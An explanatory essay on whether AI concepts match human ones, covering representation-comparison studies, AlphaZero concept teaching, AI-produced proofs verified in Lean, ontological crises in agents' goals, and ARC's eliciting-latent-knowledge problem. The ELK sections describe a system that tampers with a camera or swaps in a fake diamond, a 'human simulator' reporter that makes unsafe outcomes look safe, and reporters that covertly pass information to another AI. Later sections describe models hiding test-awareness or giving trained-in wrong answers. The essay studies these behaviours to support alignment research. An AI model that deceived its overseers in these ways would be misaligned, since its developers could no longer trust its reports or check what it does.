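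*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well representations from the language model Llama 3 predict people's choices about objects. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Because people do not always agree with each other, the paper puts the ceiling on accuracy at about 68%. Llama 3's representations predicted human choices but stayed below that ceiling. People already have words for all the objects, so the test had little chance of finding a concept that people lack.

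A single task can also make a model look more human than it is. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities between concepts derived from feature lists, triplet choices and ratings of pairs. People's answers gave much the same structure across the tasks, but the language models' answers did not. The structure from the models' feature lists accounted for 78% of the variation in the distances derived from people's triplet choices, while the structure from the models' ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test newer ones with more than one task.

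Vision models can judge images differently from people even when they recognize objects very well. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested such models on three kinds of image triplet, from broad distinctions between categories to fine distinctions within one. They then trained the models further with a method called AligNet, which is based on human similarity judgements. This brought all the models' judgements closer to people's and helped most with the broad distinctions. In one of the three settings, people agreed with the majority answer 89.21% of the time, and the retrained models did so even more often.

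So developers can correct some differences between human and machine concepts, at least for everyday objects. This helps anyone trying to build AI that understands instructions as people do. But it is not evidence that capable minds converge without help, because the models became more like people by learning from people's answers.

### Networks and brains

Researchers also compare the activity of neural networks with brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans. In most, people read, listened or watched while in a scanner, and a language model processed the same material. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the brain activity from weighted sums of the model's activity. A model gets a higher "brain score" when these predictions are more accurate.

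Larger models tend to get higher scores, which fits the Platonic hypothesis. But a larger model also gives the formula more numbers to work with. When one of the reviewed studies allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, scored almost as high as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the evidence supports a link between capability and similarity to the brain, but these two results make the link rather weak.

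A brain score also measures similarity in only one direction. The formula can give weight to the parts of a network that help predict the brain and none to the rest. A network could therefore score highly while containing many representations that no brain has, including members of the set that Pierucci and colleagues call *X*.

### Learning from the same data

Two networks may agree because they learned the same thing about the world, or only because they learned the quirks of the same data, such as a shared collection of photographs. Agreement is better evidence that they learned about the world if they were trained on different collections, and better still if they were trained on different kinds of data. This is why so much of the debate is about vision and language.

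Even there, the data have a common source, because people choose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. The computer scientist Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who had advised three of the four researchers who proposed the original hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. He pointed out that people go to art museums even though they could read the catalogue. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, told the magazine that scientists look for what is universal, and that models' similarities explain more than their differences. That is a reasonable way to look for a theory, but anyone who wants to know whether an AI system will misunderstand us also has to consider the differences.

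Huh and colleagues admit that AI researchers often try to make systems that reason like humans and tend to choose designs that run well on existing chips. These shared choices could also make networks look alike, even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

A better test would use data less shaped by human habits. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained models that predict how atoms interact. All seven had learned the same periodic organisation of the chemical elements, despite differing in design and training data. Chemists found that organisation in the nineteenth century, so people and machines seem to have reached the same concept from the same facts. But chemistry may be unusually likely to produce such agreement, because any good model of atoms would have to capture the regular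 pattern of the elements.

Similar representations can also stand for different things. Landau and Keren argue that networks might agree simply because models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. What a structure represents depends on how the rest of the network uses it, as with the state that responds to dogs and badly lit horses.

None of the systems in these studies is a superintelligence. These comparisons require access to a network's internal activity, so researchers have mostly used openly available models, which are less capable than the best ones. The test items are mostly familiar things such as animals, vehicles and school science, and agreement about those is weak evidence of agreement about subjects that people understand poorly. Chess and mathematics programs that already outperform people offer a more direct test.

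## Whether people could follow what a superhuman system knows

Computer programs have long played chess better than any person, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Whether people can learn what such systems know bears on Conitzer's third level, where nobody can understand what an AI is doing.

### McGinn and Deutsch

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may never be able to understand some truths. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, could never grasp the idea of an electron, and McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds had evolved without similar limits.

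McGinn's main example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and we know the brain through our senses, which don't show us experiences. He concluded that we have no way to understand the property that links the two, although it may be ordinary and another kind of mind might find it simple.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey can't even understand the question of what an electron is. People do understand the questions McGinn thinks they can't answer, so the comparison with monkeys is weaker than it looks.

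The physicist David Deutsch argues the opposite in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he calls people *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He bases this on the fact that even a simple general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. If brains are universal in the same way, a superior mind could only be faster or have more memory, and people can make up for both with paper and machines.

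But a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone with a pencil and enough years could do every multiplication in a chess network and arrive at its move without learning why the move is good. Deutsch therefore also has to show that people's ability to find explanations is universal, and his best evidence is the success of science. That success consists of things people managed to understand, so it is consistent with McGinn's view.

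### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations.

In 2022 Tom McGrath and colleagues used probes to search AlphaZero's network for concepts that human chess players use, such as material balance and king safety, and found many of them. AlphaZero could not have copied these concepts from people, so this is better evidence that AI and human concepts converge than similar results from language models, which learn from human writing. But the probes could only find concepts the researchers already had.

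Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that people lacked. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to need something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
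2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a small set of weights, applied to the numbers that make up the network's activity, that gave the chosen line a higher score at every move. For example, if the activity was (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) on a rejected one, the weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1. Such a set of weights was a candidate concept.
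3. They tested whether they could teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving it. This student trained on some of the positions and then took a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

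Fewer than 1.8% of candidates passed both filters. Even these may not have been new to everyone, since players can know an idea that doesn't appear in a sample of games.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. One had a rating between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

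| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Overall, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen, so chance is a plausible explanation.

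The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who had seen AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, although Schut and colleagues made that comparison for the student network. The players might have learned to guess AlphaZero's general preferences, or the later puzzles might have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

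The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned something real. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the training and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

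Chess players already know every element of that plan, including the provocation. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant. People learn rules such as bringing the king to safety early, but AlphaZero ignores them when something else works better. The players were therefore learning new uses for concepts they already had.

The study shows at most that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. The filters removed every concept the student network could not learn, so grandmasters never had the chance to learn those concepts.

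### Correct moves without an explanation

Chess players can also look up perfect play without getting any explanation of it. An *endgame tablebase* lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces on the board. A computer builds one by working backwards from the checkmates. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. By 2018 programmers had covered positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

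One forced mate in these tables takes 549 moves. Anyone can look up each move to confirm it is correct, but long stretches of such games look aimless even to experts. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster would understand an earlier computer-generated win of 262 moves no better than a beginner would.

The only known answer to why one of these moves wins is a huge list of replies and replies to those replies. There may be a shorter explanation, but there may be none, since a true statement need not be true for a simple reason. If there is none, a superintelligence could remember more of the list than we can, but there would be nothing more for it to understand. McGinn's closure requires an explanation that some other mind could grasp, so a tablebase is not an example of it. Nor does a tablebase refute Deutsch, because he claims only that people can understand whatever has an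 explanation.

People can still learn from perfect play. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook when a computer used a database to defend perfectly. He failed to win within the fifty moves allowed, because the computer defended in ways he didn't expect. He studied the endgame and won a rematch on the fiftieth move.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

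In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It concludes that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof as a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

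Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier results, so it doesn't matter how unreliable the author is.

However, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". That statement is easy to prove, and Lean accepts the proof, but the original problem is still open. Somebody has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

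Experts did this for the most striking result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had written with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

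These checks leave little doubt about whether the hypothesis is true. Some other claims are harder to assess. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and warned that those without formal proofs could contain errors. It later announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another million-dollar problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

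### What the proofs leave unexplained

Mathematicians believe OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but they have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford said the point had been to gain understanding as well as an answer.

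The paper may not explain the proof that Lean checked. The Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who understood the paper might therefore understand an argument that nobody has verified, and still not know why the verified one works. The same could happen whenever an AI system gives a correct answer with a readable explanation of how it reached it.

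Alpöge does not fully understand his own result. He chose the approach, but he said Claude then "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. He warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at twenty pages per working day would take about fifty years.

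But the length of a proof's first version is a poor guide to how hard the proof is to understand. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts took 49 pages to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) also singles out the proof as a recent AI proof that human experts have unpacked.

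Many of its ideas were familiar. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had "toyed with" much of what it uses but had not put it together. The grandmasters found something similar in AlphaZero's plans. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to Keating at first glance. Radziwiłł, who had shortened the earlier proof, said the new one did not answer the question "why?" at all.

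Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one, and he admits that the code "is full of garbage". He may be right, but mathematicians don't always find a simpler argument. In 1976 they used a computer to check the many cases in a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The mathematician Terence Tao points out that, fifty years later, nobody has found a conceptually clear proof.

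### A proof too long to read

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gives two reasons why people might fail to understand a proof. Its author may have explained it badly, or it may be too complicated to get through in a lifetime. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* reports this distinction from interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, suggests in the same article that researchers could break a long proof into parts and study them one at a time.

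The Riemann proof fits Deutsch's view fairly well. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so every new definition in it is built from ones that people already understand. A trained reader could understand any given line but lacks the time and memory to work through them all. McGinn could reply that a reader could understand every step without understanding the proof, just as the child who can't follow a forced mate in four knows how all the pieces move. There may be an idea that unifies the 17 million lines and that no human mind can grasp. Nobody has found such an idea, but people have had the proof for only a short time.

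For the argument about AI, how long understanding takes may matter more than whether Deutsch or McGinn is right. Suppose an AI system running a power grid proposes a change that it has to make within an hour, and an engineer would need ten years to understand why. Deutsch would say she can understand the reason and McGinn might say she can't, but either way she has to decide without understanding it. Mathematicians can wait, and they can use Lean to check that a result is correct. In most subjects where people might want a superintelligence's help, they can't wait and have no such check. For example, no program can certify a new drug as safe the way Lean certifies a proof.

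AI systems might also shorten the delay by explaining their results. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, who was also interviewed, hopes they will become better than people at both proving results and explaining them. Language models can already explain what people know as many times as a learner needs. But the mismatch Hansen's team found is a reason to check that each explanation fits its result.

### What a language model can put into words

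A system can explain only the internal states it can put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tried to identify these states in language models. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, is described by Pierucci and colleagues as looking for patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly.

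Suppose that slightly strengthening one pattern raises the chance that the model will soon write "Paris" from 2% to 5%, while strengthening another has no effect on any later word. Only the first pattern can influence what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of reportable patterns *J-space* and describe it as a form of global workspace. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind in which only a small part of what the brain processes becomes widely available for speech, planning and memory.

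J-space covers only part of the model's activity. Even a model that tried to give a complete and honest account of its reasoning could therefore leave out states that affected its answer.

But J-space doesn't mark the boundary between the concepts a model shares with people and those it doesn't. A state outside J-space need not be alien. Most people can't explain how they keep their balance on a bicycle, but a physicist can. Researchers who study when a state occurs and what it does may likewise be able to describe it, even if the model can't report it. And a state inside J-space may lead to the right word without matching our concept, as with Quine's "gavagai".

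Pierucci and colleagues describe another method, which tests how much of a model's activity can be put into words. One program describes the activity in ordinary language, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the description may have been bad, or some of the activity may have no adequate description. A good reconstruction isn't conclusive either, because the programs might have developed a code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss.

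### A concept that no one can learn

Failing to work out what a model's internal state represents wouldn't refute Deutsch, because people might still learn the concept with more time or a better teacher. Working it out wouldn't refute McGinn either, because he claims only that some truths are beyond human understanding.

The AlphaZero study suggests a way to get better evidence. Researchers could give the same examples to people and to another AI system, then test both on new cases. If the AI system learned the concept quickly but talented people made no progress after years of good teaching, the concept might well be one that people cannot learn.

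There was a hint of this pattern with one of AlphaZero's concepts, which involved using an advantage in space instead of winning back lost material. Another network had learned the concept, so it passed the teachability filter. But a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the training missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept and suggested that learning it might take more examples.

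## How a new model of the world can leave a goal undefined

A different understanding of the world does not by itself give an AI different goals, but it could leave an existing goal undefined. If a system learns a better model of the world that no longer contains the things its goal mentions, it has to work out what the goal now means.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The old goal gave a value to every arrangement of moving atoms but gives none to a quantum state, so the agent cannot tell which of its plans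 is best until something translates the goal. A good translation exists, because physicists can define temperature in quantum physics, but the agent's original goal does not contain it.

An agent whose only goal is a high number from its reward channel never has this problem, because its inputs stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc thinks this is a poor solution. Developers want the agent to change something in the world. The reward is only a proxy for that change, and the agent might learn to manipulate the reward.

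### The corridor

De Blanc works through a small case in which the translation succeeds. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that turns each new position into a set of probabilities over the old ones. The value of a new position *s* is then the average value of the old positions *o* that it might correspond to:

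new value of *s* = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × old value of *o*

He chooses φ by asking how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a position in the new model, convert it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of a move, and convert the answer back. The closer this comes to the new model's own prediction, the better the translation. The same has to work in the other direction, and both models should predict that the agent will see the same things. A simple search program, run ten times, found this as its best answer:

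| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends are easy to match because they look different from every other position. The new middle position is two steps from each end, unlike any old position. Old position 2 was one step from the left end and two from the right, and old position 3 was the reverse. The middle therefore resembles both equally, and its probability splits about evenly between them.

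The split makes no difference to this agent, which should still go to the right end. Only old position 4 had any value, and only new position 5 corresponds to it, so new position 5 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. If the agent's goal had been to stand at old position 3, new position 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle position 0.496. The agent would go to new position 4, but if something blocked the way, it would treat the middle as about half as good.

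De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take far too much computation for a large model.

### A corridor without ends

Suppose instead that the agent has never been to either end, and it learns that the corridor is a ring of five identical positions. In the old model, an agent at the right end is certain to see that it is there, but in the new one, no agent can ever see an end. De Blanc's measure gives an infinite penalty to any translation that makes something certain in one model impossible in the other. Every φ therefore gets an infinite penalty, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

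The agent could still translate its goal in some other way, for example:

- "Go as far right as possible." It walks round the ring forever.
- "Stand where the right end was supposed to be." It takes two steps to the right and stops.
- "Treat all five positions alike, since nothing distinguishes them." Every position has the same value, so it has no reason to move.
- "Only a real right end counts." It spends its time looking for a hidden wall, on the slim chance that the old model was right.

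These agents have the same map and started with the same goal, and no further fact about the corridor would show which of them is right. Each agent's behavior depends on a rule for translating goals, which may be its designers' choice or an accident of its training. A change in understanding can therefore change what an agent pursues without giving it any new desire. But this supports only step 3. The agent that walks in circles is not doing what its designers meant, but it conflicts with them only if they need the corridor.

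### The diamond maximizer

*Ontology identification* is the problem of giving an advanced agent a goal that keeps its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes in ways nobody foresaw. An article of the same name on the forum LessWrong explains the problem with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The example uses diamond because it seems so easy to define as carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

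Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build this AI with unlimited computing power. It can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. It then sees the results of quantum physics experiments. We would expect a sensible agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to keep making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has a formula for it.

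This AI cannot take that step, because it cannot represent a universe without indivisible atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. The AI will therefore try to make more diamond in the universe outside that computer, and we cannot predict what it would do to our universe in the process. It behaves like the agent that looks for a hidden wall, because it cares only about a world that almost certainly does not exist.

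Even an AI that could rebind its goal would have to choose what the goal covers. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the word "carbon" in the original goal does not settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. People who think of a person as a single, indivisible thing may never have to ask which parts of a mind matter. Once they know that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, they have to decide which parts matter. Knowing more about chimpanzees' brains helps with that decision but does not settle it.

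A realistic AI would model the world at different levels of detail, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, so a discovery in physics might not change its concept of a diamond. But according to the article, such a system would probably encounter the problem earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. This requires no new physics, because training constantly changes a neural network's representations.

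### The vault and the two reporters

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned ontology identification into a problem about training neural networks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* takes a video of the room and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the predictor must somehow represent the trick, but people see only a diamond that looks safe.

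ARC would like to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is.
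- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

People are right in all the training cases, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. If people made mistakes in those cases, the human simulator would score higher, because it would copy their mistakes. The reporters disagree only when the system finds a trick that people cannot detect. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. A system that chooses its plans by the simulator's answers favors plans that make the diamond look safe, although its developers wanted it to be safe.

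Developers might try to favour the translator by penalizing complicated reporters, but this could fail for large predictors, where honesty matters most. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to translate between two models, but that translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator always takes 10 million numbers to specify, while the translator takes 1 million for a small predictor and 100 million for a large one. The penalty then favours the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one.

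Another proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data truthfully. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer clever enough to think of every trick a person could invent. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, including 32 main prizes. A proposal won a prize if it survived the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, but ARC found a new counterexample for each main family of winners. For example, many entrants wanted to reward a reporter for giving answers that help another AI. The reporter could then hide information for that AI in its answers to questions people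 cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

ARC rejected a training method if anyone could describe a possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. These failures therefore show that nobody has a method guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to questions with clear answers, so cases like carbon-14 are outside their problem. They also assumed that the predictor has something corresponding to the diamond. *Core assumptions of ELK*, a LessWrong post, argues that the problem would be unsolvable without this assumption, because there would be nothing to translate. Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI would replace our physics with a completely different one. They worried more about "messy" mismatches, where some of a network's thinking matches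 no human abstraction and has no short explanation.

### What later work has achieved

By 2026, researchers could often recover information that a language model had but did not state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to make errors. Simple probes recovered the right answers from the models' internal activity even when the models gave wrong ones. Cywiński and Ryd (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without revealing it, then found the word by examining its internal activity.

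The most ambitious tool so far is the *natural language autoencoder*, which describes a model's activity in words and then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's models. The rebuilt activity captured 60–80% of the variation in the original.

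In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activity suggested it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the edited text back into activity and used that to alter the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the descriptions capture at least some of what drives the model's behaviour.

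The descriptions also contain false claims, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. They sometimes indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly to confirm this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly and showed that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on questions with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing the model did better when it read descriptions of its own internal activity than when it read the original text. Its internal activity therefore contained information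 that the model could not report. But the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered far better from the text alone, so the information hidden in the smaller model was not unusual.

More training can also make the descriptions less useful. Scores for dating books and for revealing the method behind a mathematical answer rose at first and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activity, not for telling people what they need to know.

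A description of a model's activity can also be correct without drawing on the model's knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a program can pass some tests of earlier tools for describing activity just by reading the conversation, and that the descriptions often reflect the describing program's own knowledge rather than that of the other model. The human simulator has the same fault, since its answers are correct in the easy cases but do not come from the predictor's knowledge.

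Simply asking models what they believe has given more encouraging evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about an event from many of their responses, then compared this with their answer to a single question about how probable the event was. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weaker models' answers were much less predictive. So more capable models were better at reporting the beliefs behind their other responses, at least when they hadn't been trained to hide those beliefs.

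*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes exposing a model to a range of weaker and stronger evaluators during training, in the hope that it can later answer as it would for an ideal one. But a model that has only seen imperfect evaluators might instead learn to satisfy a slightly cleverer human, and nobody could easily tell the difference.

This work has made progress on finding facts that people already know how to state, such as a secret word or the century of a book. It does not solve the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problem, in which people cannot check the answer and the system's concepts may differ from theirs. ARC has turned to more basic questions. *Returning to ARC*, by its returning executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect misalignment. One of ARC's recent projects is a contest to estimate the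 behaviour of untrained networks with random weights.

### People who learned about atoms

People have mostly handled changes like this without trouble. They didn't stop caring about their friends when they learned that friends are made of atoms. Atomic theory added detail but left the concept of a friend in place, because that concept is still far more useful than a list of atoms for predicting who will help you move house. An AI's concepts should survive similar changes when they meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for translation.

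This is a good reply to the example from physics, and it makes the diamond maximizer look rather artificial. It is less convincing for concepts that turn out to correspond to nothing. Suppose a woman who has devoted her life to serving God stops believing in him. She might keep up the charity work, keep only the rituals, or decide that she has been wasting her time. Each is a recognizable way to continue from her old goal, just as each agent in the ring had its own version of "the right end".

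*Ontology identification* also points out that evolution gave us ways of representing other people, along with desires that attach to those representations. Learning physics does not remove them, but an AI may lack this help. Still, some people feel that a universe of atoms leaves no room for love or free will, which the article describes as a crisis of the same kind.

### An agent that asks

An AI could also treat its goal as uncertain and ask people what they meant. Suppose the agent in the ring calculates that its designers are equally likely to want it to stop or to keep walking. If doing the right thing is worth 1 and the wrong thing 0, guessing is worth 0.5 on average. If asking always gets the right answer but takes 0.1 off the value, asking is worth 0.9, so the agent asks.

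But the same agent would act without asking if it were more than 90% confident in one translation, even a wrong one. This approach therefore depends on the agent noticing that its goal has become ambiguous. It must also be able to find people to ask. *Ontology identification* warns that an AI whose goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms might find none in a quantum universe. That seems a smaller problem than the original, since the agent has to translate only the concept of a programmer into its new model, and the programmers can help with the rest of the goal.

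A more serious difficulty is that people can only answer questions they understand. If an AI proposed two translations of "a healthy forest" that no ecologist could follow, it would have to describe them in simpler terms. The ecologist's answer would then be only as good as the description, and a description from a human simulator would make a bad option sound fine. Asking works well as long as people can understand the choice, which is a good reason to build systems that ask. When they can't, asking depends on a solution to ARC's problem.

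### Goals that attach to robust concepts

If training gives a modern AI system goals at all, they will be stated in whatever concepts the system has learned, not in terms of carbon atoms specified by a programmer. Those concepts may survive changes in its model of the world. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by the AI researcher Alex Turner, describes how fairly simple training could produce an AI that cares about diamonds. Such a system would have a reason to protect its concept of a diamond, because losing it would probably mean fewer diamonds. Whether this protection would last through repeated redesign is a separate question.

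A critic quoted in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that the system would more likely end up with goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, or being near diamonds. Turner replies that it might have those goals as well as the one about diamonds. He agrees that the right goal may be hard to instil, but thinks simple changes to training would plausibly help. Neither has tested this on an advanced system.

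Robust concepts would make an ontological crisis less likely, but the system's goal would also need to be based on the right concept. A system meant to value diamonds might have learned to value "glittering stones" instead, and that concept may survive a new theory of physics just as well as "diamond". The comparisons of neural networks also suggest that different systems agree more about broad categories than about fine distinctions, so even the right concept could leave borderline cases unclear.

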